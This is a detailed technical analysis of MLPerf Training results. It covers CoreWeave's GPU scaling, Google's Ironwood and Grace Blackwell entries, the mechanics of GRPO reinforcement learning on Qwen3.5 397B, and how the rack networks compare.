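A pipeline shows the effect. Suppose it has eight stages with one chip each, and each stage takes one time slot per sequence, ignoring the memory limit. With 2,048 chips, there are 256 pipelines, and each processes 60 sequences per step. The last sequence needs seven more slots after it leaves the first stage, so the step takes 60 + 7 = 67 slots, and each stage is idle for 10% of them. With 8,192 chips, there are 1,024 pipelines with 15 sequences each. The step takes 22 slots, and the idle share rises to 32%. Four times as many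 chips make the step only about three times as fast. Engineers can shrink the gaps with better schedules but can't remove them entirely.

Communication also gets harder to hide, because chips can exchange data during a computation without losing time only if the computation lasts long enough. NVIDIA says its June software hid nearly all the all-to-all traffic once the pipeline was full, for a gain of 8%. Communication at the start and end of each step is harder to hide, and these periods take up a larger share of the time as the steps get shorter. Using more chips also makes it more likely that one of them is slow, and all the others have to wait for it. CoreWeave describes checking clock speeds, temperatures and firmware across its machines before a large run for this reason.

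A bigger batch would give each chip more work, but past a certain size it wastes most of that work. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all possible text. Averaging over more sequences makes the estimate less noisy, which allows a larger adjustment per step. Once the noise is small, further averaging hardly changes the direction. A common approximation for the number of steps S needed with a batch of size B is

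S = S_min × (1 + B* / B),

where S_min is the number of steps with an unlimited batch and B* depends on the model and how far its training has progressed. If B is much smaller than B*, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. If B equals B*, doubling it reduces the steps by only a quarter, so the run needs 50% more data. At four times B*, doubling saves just 10% of the steps.

The benchmark's rule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, reflects the same limit. MLCommons uses 2.4 × 10^−5 × √(B / 16,384), where B is the batch size, so doubling the batch raises the learning rate by only 41%.

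The server maker HPE showed how much large batches can slow training on a small system. In the June statements, it describes training Llama 3.1 405B on one GB300 rack in the open division, where it could change the settings. The first attempt took 475 minutes. On the same hardware, HPE cut the time to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, and to 50 minutes by also using a smaller batch.

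DeepSeek-V3 entrants in the closed division do not have this freedom. MLCommons found in tests that the model still ran efficiently on the hardware at batches of 512 to about 2,000 sequences. It set the much higher minimum to match DeepSeek's own training, whose batches peaked at 15,360, and to rule out record attempts with unrealistically small batches. The minimum is sensible for a test of large-scale pretraining, but it favours big clusters, which need large batches to keep their chips busy, over small ones that could reach the target with less data.

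### CoreWeave's series from June

These effects are easy to see in the June round because CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-V3 on three sizes of the same GB300 system. It was the only entrant to use more than 2,048 GB300 GPUs on the benchmark.

| GPUs | Minutes | Speed-up over 2,048 GPUs | Scaling efficiency | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 1.00 | 100% | 11,346 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79 | 90% | 12,657 |
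| 8,192 | 2.02 | 2.74 | 69% | 16,548 |

Chip-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the run's length in minutes, a rough measure of the hardware time used. Four times as many GPUs trained the model 2.74 times as fast, so the largest run used 46% more chip-minutes than the smallest to reach the same loss. A customer who pays by the GPU-hour would pay 46% more for the largest run, which finished three and a half minutes sooner.

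CoreWeave called this "near-linear scaling efficiency" in its statement to MLCommons. That is defensible for the step from 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, where efficiency was 90%, but not for the next doubling, which made training only 1.53 times as fast, an efficiency of 77%. In its blog post, CoreWeave also promises faster training without "diminishing returns from communication bottlenecks or infrastructure constraints". Its training times do show diminishing returns, though they don't show the cause.

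The result is still respectable. The network company Cisco reported scaling efficiency of 76% to 80% when it doubled the number of GPUs on other language-model pretraining benchmarks in the same round, and CoreWeave achieved about the same at 8,192 GPUs with a model that depends heavily on communication between GPUs. A fixed minimum batch size also makes good scaling harder than it would be if the batch could grow with the cluster without requiring more training data.

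A simple model known as Amdahl's law fits the series reasonably well. It divides the time into a part that shrinks in proportion to the number of chips and a part that stays constant. If n is the number of GPUs divided by 2,048, the times at the two ends of the series give

minutes ≈ 0.85 + 4.69 / n.

For 4,096 GPUs the formula predicts 3.19 minutes, which is 3% above the actual time and within MLPerf's usual noise. It predicts about 1.4 minutes for 16,384 GPUs, and never less than 0.85 minutes for any number of GPUs. Three measurements are too few to trust the formula far beyond the data, and new software could reduce the 0.85-minute constant. But the formula gives an idea of how close these runs are to the point where extra chips barely shorten training.

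### Google's 1.70 minutes against CoreWeave's 2.02

Both runs used 8,192 accelerators, so the number of chips doesn't explain the difference in time. Google's time is 16% shorter, which makes its system 19% faster. With a 5% margin of error on each result, the lead could be anywhere from about 8% to 31%, which is too large to dismiss as noise.

The two rounds were five months apart, and software for this benchmark was improving quickly, so the results don't show that an Ironwood chip is 19% faster than a GB300 GPU. NVIDIA reports that the speed of its GB300 GPUs on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 teraflops in the three months around the June round, a gain of 27% on unchanged hardware. CoreWeave's time may already include some of that gain, and not all of it would carry over to 8,192 GPUs, but software alone could still account for the difference between Google's and CoreWeave's times.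 In November, a system of 10,240 GB300 GPUs beat Google's time, though with 25% more chips.

The networks also differ. All 8,192 Ironwood chips fit into one pod, where the same kind of link connects every chip to its neighbours. CoreWeave's GPUs fill at least 114 racks, with very fast connections inside each rack and Ethernet between racks. Google's network may therefore lose less speed at this scale. An Ironwood time on 2,048 chips would help test this. If it were close to CoreWeave's 5.54 minutes, Google's advantage at 8,192 chips would have to come mostly from better scaling. A much shorter time would suggest faster chips or more efficient programs.

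CoreWeave trained in MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. The code for Google's entry would show which format and software the Ironwood run used. FP8 is the obvious candidate because it doubles the chip's peak speed. The software was probably MaxText, Google's open-source language-model training program, perhaps with Tokamax, a library of routines tuned for TPUs. Jajoo and colleagues recommend both for Ironwood.

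It isn't possible to tell from the time alone whether Google trained in FP8 or BF16. If the run processed 3.4 to 4.3 billion tokens, the chips averaged 20% to 25% of their FP8 peak, or 39% to 50% of their BF16 peak, and either would be plausible for a mixture-of-experts model on this many chips. If Google used BF16, it could make training considerably faster by switching to FP8. If it already used FP8, further gains would have to come mainly from reducing the time the matrix units spend waiting.

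## Agentic reinforcement learning on 640 Ironwood chips

Google's other known Ironwood training time is for Qwen3.5 397B GRPO, the only one of the seven benchmarks that uses reinforcement learning. A system of 640 chips took 18.02 minutes to train the model to the target accuracy on coding tasks. According to the Cailian Press brief on 东方财富网, the system generated code and learned from it at the same time, so the training chips spent less than 3% of their time waiting.

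A central hardware problem in reinforcement learning is that the training chips can easily run out of data and have to wait for more. Pretraining uses text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its training data during the run.

### The model and its tasks

The model's full name is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. It has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion (4.3%) are active for any one token. Training therefore takes about 0.10 trillion operations per token, less than half as many as DeepSeek-V3 needs. Google's guide to serving the model on Ironwood lists the size of its weights as 400 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. Three Ironwood chips have enough memory to hold the weights, but little more.

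Some of the model's layers use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Ordinary attention stores data about every earlier token in a KV cache that grows with the text. Linear attention therefore reduces the memory and computation needed for long outputs, which helps with a model that may reason for thousands of tokens before it answers.

NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5*, a guide to post-training these models with the company's NeMo RL software, gives an idea of the scale involved. Its GRPO recipe for the 397B model uses 256 GPUs and limits each rollout (one attempt at a task) to 8,192 new tokens. vLLM generates the rollouts, and Megatron trains the model. For training, the recipe divides the layers into eight pipeline stages of 32 GPUs and spreads each stage's experts over all 32. The guide is for general use, so MLPerf's settings may differ.

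NVIDIA warns that a low token limit can cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. Measured accuracy may then be close to zero even though training metrics look normal. A high limit makes the longest rollouts take longer. MLPerf benchmark times must therefore depend a good deal on the limit MLCommons chose.

Coding suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the work. In a typical setup, the model writes a program, and a sandbox (an isolated environment) runs it against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. It is not established which tasks the MLPerf benchmark uses, how it checks the answers, or what accuracy a model must reach for the timing to end.

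MLCommons' reasons for adding the benchmark are also unclear, but the suite had an obvious gap. No MLPerf Training benchmark had required a system to generate its own training data since MLCommons dropped Mini Go, so a system could do well on every benchmark and still be poor at a kind of training that AI companies now rely on.

### How agentic the benchmark is

A coding agent usually works over several turns. It might read a program's files, change one, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. In simpler forms of reinforcement learning, the model gives one complete answer, which is then tested. GRPO works with both approaches, and it is unclear which the benchmark uses.

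The Cailian Press brief calls it the first MLPerf benchmark for agentic reinforcement learning, presumably following Google. Koparkar's NVIDIA post calls it only "reinforcement learning post-training", but uses "agentic" for MLPerf Endpoints, a separate benchmark in which finished models do coding and office work. NVIDIA would have had good reason to use the word here too if the models called tools over many turns, so its absence is weak evidence for the simpler design. "Agentic" may just mean that the tasks resemble the work of coding agents.

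The two designs make different demands on a system. When an agent calls a tool, generation for that rollout stops until the tool returns a result. The chips must either keep the rollout's KV cache in memory or move it out and back. CPUs have to run the tools, perhaps in thousands of sandboxes at once. Google Cloud offers software for this kind of work called Agent Substrate, which can restore an idle agent session in under 500 milliseconds, according to its monthly recap, *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026). If the benchmark asks for single answers, most of these difficulties disappear, and Google's 18.02 minutes would be weak evidence of how well Ironwood handles training with many tool calls.

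### One step of GRPO

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

The usual method until then, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, alongside the first. The critic estimates how well an attempt is likely to turn out, and PPO compares the actual result with that estimate. The critic is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. This saves a lot of memory for a model like Qwen3.5 397B, which takes up 6.4 terabytes during training at the common figure of 16 bytes per parameter. A critic of the same size would double that.

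A GRPO step begins with a batch of tasks. For each one, the model generates a group of rollouts. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the attempts differ. Suppose it makes eight attempts at one task, and two of the programs pass the tests. The rewards are then two 1s and six 0s. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than its group:

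advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training will make the tokens in the two passing rollouts more likely and, less strongly, those in the six failing ones less likely.

The advantages depend on how hard the task is for the model at that moment:

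| Rollouts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a strong effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides nothing to learn from, although it took as much work to generate. One NVIDIA recipe uses dynamic sampling, which discards such groups and draws other tasks to replace them. The recipe triples the number of tasks it draws to allow for the discarded groups.

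Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if a successful rollout includes unnecessary steps, training reinforces those too. Over many rollouts, training still favors useful steps because they appear more often in the successful ones.

The program then adjusts the weights. For each token, it calculates a ratio r, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model generated it. The objective that training tries to increase is

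min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps r within the stated range. A common choice for ε is 0.2. Suppose a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.20 when the model generated it, and earlier adjustments have since raised this to 0.25. The ratio is 1.25, above the limit of 1.2, so the objective stays at 1.2 × 1.73 and the program has no reason to raise the probability further on the strength of this rollout. Clipping prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much. If the same token were in a failed rollout, the minimum would select the unclipped value, 1.25 × (−0.58), and training would continue to push the probability back down.

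The original version of GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens in each rollout and then over the group. It therefore discourages long failures less strongly per token, with each token in a failed rollout of 8,000 tokens counting an eighth as much as one in a failed rollout of 1,000. The original version also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen reference copy.

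When mixture-of-experts models are pretrained, the loss often includes a small term that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. According to NVIDIA's guide, one of the company's training programs left this term on by default during reinforcement learning, where it conflicted with maximizing reward and severely reduced accuracy. NVIDIA's recipes for that program now set the term to zero.

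At the end of the step, the chips that generate need the new weights. One copy is about 400 gigabytes, which would take four seconds to send over a single Ironwood link, or a fraction of a second over many links in parallel. In November, Google released TPU Sync, an open-source library. According to InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs* (2026), it moves weights and KV caches between TPU memory, host memory, shared storage and the data-centre network. Google Cloud's recap lists reinforcement learning among the library's uses, but it is unclear whether the MLPerf run used it.

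### Why generation is slow

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for learning from it. Generation can still take longer, because a model generates text one token at a time and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each token.

Generating one token for a single rollout requires reading 17 gigabytes of weights, at one byte per parameter. One Ironwood chip can read 7,300 gigabytes per second from memory, so this would take it about 2.3 milliseconds. Its matrix units would need only about 7 microseconds for the arithmetic at peak speed, so they would be idle more than 99% of the time.

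Generating many rollouts side by side helps, because each weight read from memory is then used for several of them. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less when only a few rollouts are running, because different tokens use different experts. With hundreds of rollouts in progress, the chips read nearly all 400 gigabytes for every round of new tokens. Four Ironwood chips can read that much in about 14 milliseconds, which limits each rollout to roughly 73 tokens per second. At that rate, a rollout of 8,192 tokens would take almost two minutes.

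During those 14 milliseconds, the four chips could do the arithmetic for about 7,400 rollouts. But after storing the weights, they have only 368 gigabytes of memory left, or about 50 megabytes for each of those rollouts. The memory will probably fill up, or the tasks run out, well before the matrix units are fully busy. Google could have spread each copy of the model over more chips. This would have generated each rollout faster, but the chips would have had to exchange data more often for every token.

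Learning from finished rollouts is more like pretraining. All the tokens are already known, so the chips can process thousands of them each time they read a weight.

Rollouts also vary in length, which makes the problem worse. The model may solve one task in 500 tokens and reason about another until it reaches the token limit. If the system must finish every rollout before it updates the weights, the longest one determines how long generation takes.

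A 100-step run in NVIDIA's guide shows how much capacity can sit idle. NVIDIA trained a smaller, 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 32 GPUs. Its validation accuracy rose from about 0.33 to 0.69, while the average rollout shrank from about 5,500 tokens to 2,500 as the model learned to reason more concisely. The limit was 8,192 tokens per rollout. If at least one rollout in each batch reached that limit and all ran at the same speed, the average rollout would have been in progress for 67% of the generation time at the start of training and 31% at the end. The rest of the capacity would be idle unless the system could start new tasks.

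### Generating and learning at the same time

A system can avoid much of this idle time by dividing its chips into two pools, one that generates rollouts continuously and one that learns from those that are ready. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, a guide to post-training another model, describes such a system. The system runs GRPO asynchronously, with separate groups of machines for generation, training, and judge models, which score answers that a simple test can't check.

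If, for example, each pool needs 30 seconds for its part of a step and the two take turns, a step lasts 60 seconds and each pool is idle half the time. If the generating pool instead starts on the next batch while the training pool works on the last one, a step finishes every 30 seconds. The generating pool also no longer has to wait for its slowest rollout, because it can start new tasks as other rollouts finish.

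The drawback is that rollouts come from slightly outdated weights. For example, while the training pool is producing version 11 of the model, the generating pool may still be using version 10 or 9. The model is then trained on attempts that its current version might not make.

How outdated a rollout becomes depends on how many updates happen while it runs. If Google's run had needed 100 updates, like NVIDIA's run on the smaller model, there would have been one about every 11 seconds, and a rollout that took almost two minutes would have spanned about ten. The number of updates in Google's run may have been quite different, but long rollouts can fall several versions behind. An engineer can let them finish on the old weights or replace the weights midway, in which case one rollout contains output from several versions of the model.

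The ratio r in the GRPO objective partly corrects for this, because it divides each token's current probability by its probability under the weights that generated it. But clipping cancels the effect of many tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot, so some of the computation used to generate old rollouts is wasted. Very old rollouts can also make training unstable. Engineers therefore usually limit how old a rollout can be.

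Time to train is a good measure here because it includes any extra steps needed when learning from old rollouts. A system that used very old rollouts might process more tokens per second, but it would probably need more steps to reach the target accuracy. A benchmark based only on tokens per second would give that system a better score despite the extra steps.

Rounding creates a second, smaller mismatch. The generating and training programs usually do their calculations differently, so even with identical weights they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*).

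This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. If the program adds the two 1s first, the result is 258. Chips generally add in a more precise format, where the errors are far smaller, but a model performs billions of additions per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can cause the router to choose another expert.

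NVIDIA measured this mismatch in a run that used FP8 for both generation and learning on the 35-billion-parameter model. The error measure averaged about 0.0024 over the first 20 steps and 0.0031 over 126 steps. NVIDIA considers these values normal and says much higher ones may indicate a fault in how the new weights reach the generating program.

Zhang and colleagues at Google removed the mismatch on TPUs down to the last bit, using routines that give the same result regardless of how many rollouts the chip processes together. Google published their method on the same day as its MLPerf results. The method is meant for training in which every rollout comes from the current weights. If Google's MLPerf run had used it, outdated weights would still have caused a difference between the two pools.

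### What the 18.02 minutes involved

Google's 640 chips would fill exactly ten cubes of 64, so they could all have been in one pod with direct links between them. That would have made it easy to send new weights from one pool to the other. The number of chips in each pool is not established, and the memory requirement does little to narrow it down, because the 6.4 terabytes needed for training would fit in a single cube.

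The 3% figure for waiting time is almost certainly Google's own measurement, since MLPerf's results have no column for it. The other entrants' review therefore covers the 18.02-minute run time but probably not the 3%. At 3%, each training chip would have waited for about 32 seconds of the run.

Such a low figure suggests that Google let the training pool use rollouts from earlier weights. If it had used only rollouts from the current weights, the training chips could still have learned from the first finished rollouts while the others were in progress, but they would have had to wait for those first rollouts at the start of each step. It would be hard to keep that wait below 3% unless the shortest rollouts were very quick.

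The waiting share covers only the training chips, so a low one doesn't mean that the whole system was efficient. Suppose each step requires 3,000 chip-seconds of training and 7,000 of generation. The best division of 640 chips is then 192 for training and 448 for generation, with both taking 15.6 seconds per step. With 128 chips for training and 512 for generation, training takes 23.4 seconds and generation 13.7. The training chips never wait, but the generating chips are idle 42% of the time and the step takes 50% longer. Either division is consistent with Google's 3% figure. Google had good reason to look for the faster one, since MLPerf ranks entries by time, but we can't tell from the waiting share whether it succeeded.

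The measured time depends partly on luck, because the accuracy check that ends a run is noisy. The system checks accuracy by generating answers to a set of validation tasks and testing them. NVIDIA's 100-step run used up to 960 answers per check. With all 960 answers and an accuracy of 0.69, the standard error of a check is about 1.5 percentage points, as much as that model gained in four average steps. About a third of checks would be off by more than that, and using fewer answers would make the error larger. If the MLPerf benchmark uses a similar number of answers, a lucky check could end a run a few steps early. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this effect, but if checks are frequent, every run has several chances to be lucky.

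NVIDIA beat Google's time on this benchmark, reaching the target in 10.44 minutes with 1,024 of its newer Vera Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA entered results with two programs for generating rollouts, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM, so entrants evidently have some freedom in how they set up this part of the system. The choice of program could matter as much as the choice of chip, because even a very fast training pool can use only the rollouts it receives.

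## Google Cloud's runs on NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs

Between one and eight of Google Cloud's ten results in version 6.1 came from NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs. The GPU model and the benchmarks, sizes and times of these runs are not known. More is known about the June 2026 round, in which Google trained DeepSeek-V3 on several racks of NVIDIA GPUs.

### Inside a Grace Blackwell rack

NVIDIA sells Grace Blackwell in two rack models, the GB200 NVL72 and the newer GB300 NVL72. Each has 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs. A rack has 18 nodes, with four GPUs and two Grace CPUs per node.

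NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, joins all 72 GPUs through switches into a group called an NVLink domain. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second while receiving at the same rate, and the data never has to pass through a third GPU. NVIDIA's post on the June results, *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, compares the rack to "one giant GPU". The comparison is fair for communication, but each GPU still has its own memory, and software has to divide the work among the GPUs.

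Entrants often use only 16 of the 18 nodes in a rack, or 64 GPUs. This can be convenient for models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose 256 experts per layer divide evenly among 64 GPUs but not among 72. At 64 per rack, a run on 8,192 GPUs takes up 128 racks and leaves 1,024 GPUs unused, which MLPerf doesn't count.

The GB300 has a revised GPU, Blackwell Ultra, whose main advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, the original Blackwell GPU calculates twice as fast in 4-bit formats as in 8-bit ones, and Blackwell Ultra three times as fast. Blackwell Ultra also has more memory and a higher power limit, so it can hold its top speed for longer. In the June round, NVIDIA reported that GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems of the same size.

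The extra memory probably matters a lot for DeepSeek-V3, since one copy of the model needs about 10.7 terabytes during training. A GB200 GPU has 186 gigabytes, so 64 of them hold 11.9 terabytes, which leaves about 18 gigabytes per GPU for everything else. A GB300 GPU has 288 gigabytes, which leaves about 120 gigabytes per GPU across the same number of GPUs. When memory is short, the program has to discard intermediate results and recompute them in the backward pass, or spread each copy of the model over more racks, and both slow training.

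Two June results suggest that 4-bit arithmetic is only part of the GB300's advantage. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GB200 GPUs in 3.34 minutes, according to What The Chip Happened's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an analysis for investors. CoreWeave took 2.02 minutes on the same number of GB300 GPUs, which is 65% faster, even though it used an 8-bit format and so gained nothing from the faster 4-bit circuits. The lead must come from some mixture of memory, power, network and software, but we can't tell from these two times how much each contributed.

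### How Google joins the racks

NVLink ends at the edge of the rack, so a larger system needs a second network. In statements MLCommons published in June, Google wrote that its DeepSeek-V3 entry ran on multiple NVLink domains connected by RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets a network card write directly to another machine's memory without involving the processors at either end. RoCE does this over Ethernet, the standard data centre network technology. CoreWeave's GB300 racks also use RoCE, on NVIDIA's Spectrum-X version of Ethernet. Other large NVIDIA clusters use InfiniBand, a separate technology built for supercomputers.

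When too much data arrives at an Ethernet switch at once, the switch drops some of it, and the sender has to transmit it again. This is barely noticeable in ordinary web traffic, but in training, thousands of GPUs may have to wait for the missing data. Cisco describes two remedies in its June statement: large shared buffers in the switch, and packet spraying, which spreads the pieces of one transfer over many routes so that no single route fills up. Google must deal with the same problem, but it doesn't explain how in its statement, which mentions only Cluster Director, a tool that configures a training cluster's computing, network and storage.

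The second network is much slower than the first. Cisco's clusters gave each GPU 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second over RoCE, an eighteenth of the NVLink rate. Network cards for the GB300 can double that. Google's rate in MLPerf is not established, so the table below uses a range of 50 to 100 gigabytes per second.

| Gigabytes per second per chip, each way | Grace Blackwell | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
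| All-to-all traffic inside a rack | 900 (72 GPUs) | about 200 (64 chips) |
| Traffic leaving the rack | 50 to 100 | up to 150 |

The Ironwood figure in the second row is the optical bandwidth of a 64-chip cube divided by its number of chips. The cube has 96 optical links at 100 gigabytes per second each, which gives 9,600 / 64 = 150 gigabytes per second per chip.

Which network is better depends on the traffic, and the GPU rack is better for expert parallelism. In a run on 8,192 chips, each chip's roughly 100 gigabytes of expert traffic per step take half a second inside an Ironwood cube and 0.11 seconds over NVLink.

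Ironwood combines gradients between copies of the model faster than the GPU racks do. If 64 chips share each copy, each chip is responsible for 10.5 billion parameters, or 21 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. It sends roughly that amount to add up the gradients and the same again to distribute the updated parameters, 42 gigabytes in all. This takes 0.84 seconds at the GPU racks' 50 gigabytes per second and 0.28 seconds at Ironwood's 150. Engineers can overlap part of this communication with computation on either system, but the GPU racks have more of it to overlap.

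### Google's GPU entry in June

In version 6.0, Google submitted results only for DeepSeek-V3 and used no TPUs. What The Chip Happened counts 227 results in the closed division, 197 of them on NVIDIA hardware, and its tables show AMD as the only other chip maker.

Google probably used 256, 512 or 1,024 GPUs, a small fraction of the 8,192 chips in its November Ironwood system. The GPU system spanned several NVLink domains, so it had more than 72 GPUs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 times for systems of 256 to 8,192 GPUs, and What The Chip Happened names NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Azure as the only organisations with runs on 2,048 or more.

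The run's time is not established. Judging by CoreWeave's June results, 1,024 GB300 GPUs would probably have needed ten to eleven minutes with that month's software. By November, NVIDIA had reached 8.03 minutes with the same number of GB300 GPUs. A run on GB200 GPUs would have taken longer.

Google said its results showed "exceptional scaling performance" and "superb computational efficiency", but gave no figures. Even a very good training time on 1,024 GPUs would not show how well Google's network performs with 8,192.

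### What a rival's run on the same GPU would show

When two companies train the same model on the same number of identical GPUs, any difference in their times comes mostly from the cloud provider's network between racks, its software settings and how carefully its engineers remove slow machines. For a customer choosing between Google Cloud and CoreWeave, that comparison is more useful than a record set on a chip that only one of them offers.

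No such pair is established for Google in either round. If one of Google's November runs trained DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GB300 GPUs, its time could be compared with NVIDIA's 8.03 minutes. A Google run on a very large GB200 system could be compared with Microsoft Azure's run on 10,240 GPUs, which Koparkar mentions.

Small differences would mean little, because MLPerf results usually have an error of about 5% each, so two equally good systems could appear 10% apart. AMD reported in June that its partners' times on two Llama benchmarks were within 6% of its own, and presented this as evidence that customers can reproduce its results. It is evidence of that, but chance alone would also produce a gap of about that size.

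A pair of small systems is also a weak test of the network. NVIDIA's November run on 1,024 GPUs took seven to nine seconds per step, if it needed about as many steps as the June runs. Combining gradients takes 0.84 seconds, about a tenth of that. On a cloud with a network half as fast, each step would take at most another tenth longer, and might take no longer if the program could keep computing during the exchange. A poor network would be obvious in a run the size of CoreWeave's on 8,192 GPUs, where a step lasted about two seconds and the same exchange would take up about 40% of it, or 20% with the faster network cards.

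Identical GPUs can run at different speeds if they draw different amounts of power. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, tested Llama 2 70B LoRA on the GH200 and the H200, two NVIDIA systems from the generation before Blackwell with closely related GPUs. Training took 30% to 35% longer on the GH200. KRAI measured about 510 watts per GH200 during training and 700 per H200, and attributed most of the gap in training time to this difference in power. A cloud provider that limits power to suit its cooling or electricity supply could therefore post a slower time even if its network performs well.

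Software is likely to vary less, because many entrants start from NVIDIA's code. KRAI adapted NVIDIA's program from an earlier round, and CoreWeave used NVIDIA's NeMo framework for its Llama 3.1 405B run. If Google also started from NVIDIA's code, a matched pair would come closer to isolating the effects of the network and the condition of the machines.

### The same benchmark on both kinds of chip

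If Google ran the same benchmark on both Ironwood and Grace Blackwell in one round, the results would be the closest comparison of the two chips within a single company. The ten November results may well include such a benchmark, since Google had already prepared DeepSeek-V3 for NVIDIA GPUs in June, but this has not been established.

Across the two rounds, Google almost certainly trained DeepSeek-V3 on both Ironwood TPUs and Grace Blackwell GPUs. But the GPU run was much smaller and used software from five months earlier, so the times aren't comparable, even when converted to chip-minutes. Google's Ironwood run took about 13,900 chip-minutes, compared with 8,200 for NVIDIA's November run on 1,024 GB300 GPUs, but much of that gap comes from the difference in scale.

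A fair test would use equal numbers of chips in the same round. Even then, the two programs would differ, since software for TPUs relies on Google's compiler and software for GPUs relies on NVIDIA's libraries. Google's engineers know the TPU better and have a commercial reason to tune it harder, but they can also use the GPU code that NVIDIA's engineers have spent years on. It's hard to say which advantage would matter more, so I would trust only a large gap between the chips.

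### Why Google rents out and tests a rival's chips

GB200 racks were generally available on Google Cloud, Azure and CoreWeave by the version 5.0 round in June 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia releases MLPerf Training results as it ramps AI factories*. In its June 2026 statement, Google said it chose the benchmark because its customers rely on mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3. It presented the GPUs as part of AI Hypercomputer, its package of hardware, open software and flexible payment options. This amounts to an argument for giving customers a choice, though Google didn't explicitly say why it sells both kinds of chip.

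The most likely reason is that many customers already have software for NVIDIA GPUs. A company that has spent years writing and tuning programs for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, would have to adapt and retune them for TPUs. If Google offered only TPUs, such a customer could rent GPUs elsewhere. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, describe software and a large base of developers as NVIDIA's traditional defence against competitors.

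That defence is weakening. Shan and colleagues report that Google is working with the developers of PyTorch, the most common framework for training models, and of widely used programs for running them, such as vLLM. They list Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among TPU customers. But companies of that size can afford to maintain software for two kinds of chip. A smaller company often can't, so it may choose its cloud based on access to NVIDIA GPUs.

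Google has reason to benchmark these GPUs because Azure, CoreWeave and others rent out the same ones, and it has to persuade customers that its network and software get as much performance from them. What The Chip Happened calls MLPerf a marketing channel for GPU clouds and points out that companies publish only configurations that make them look good. Google's GPU results are therefore more likely to show its systems at their best than the performance an ordinary customer gets.

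Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, uses these GPUs through Google Cloud. NVIDIA reports that the company trained and served models twice as fast on Google Cloud's GB300 racks as on the previous generation of GPUs, and that this sped up its research and reinforcement learning. NVIDIA is describing its own product, and it doesn't name the model, say how many GPUs were used or give a separate figure for training. The report is decent evidence that an AI developer wants NVIDIA hardware from Google, but it compares two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, so it doesn't show whether Ironwood would have served the company better.

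## NVIDIA's runs in the same round

NVIDIA entered version 6.1 with the GB300 NVL72, the newer of the two Grace Blackwell racks, and its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which made its MLPerf Training debut. Both racks have 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but Vera Rubin uses new designs for both chips. According to NVIDIA, Vera Rubin had the fastest time on six of the seven benchmarks, and a very large GB300 system had the fastest on the seventh, DeepSeek-V3.

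### Vera Rubin's first results

On DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs reached the target in 4.14 minutes, while 1,024 GB300 GPUs took 8.03. Both results are in the closed division, as Rojas (2026), in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*, points out. The new GPUs were 1.94 times as fast, which NVIDIA rounds to 2. It made the same comparison for the other six benchmarks, mostly on much smaller systems:

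| Benchmark | GPUs in each system | Speed of Vera Rubin relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 | 128 | 1.4 |

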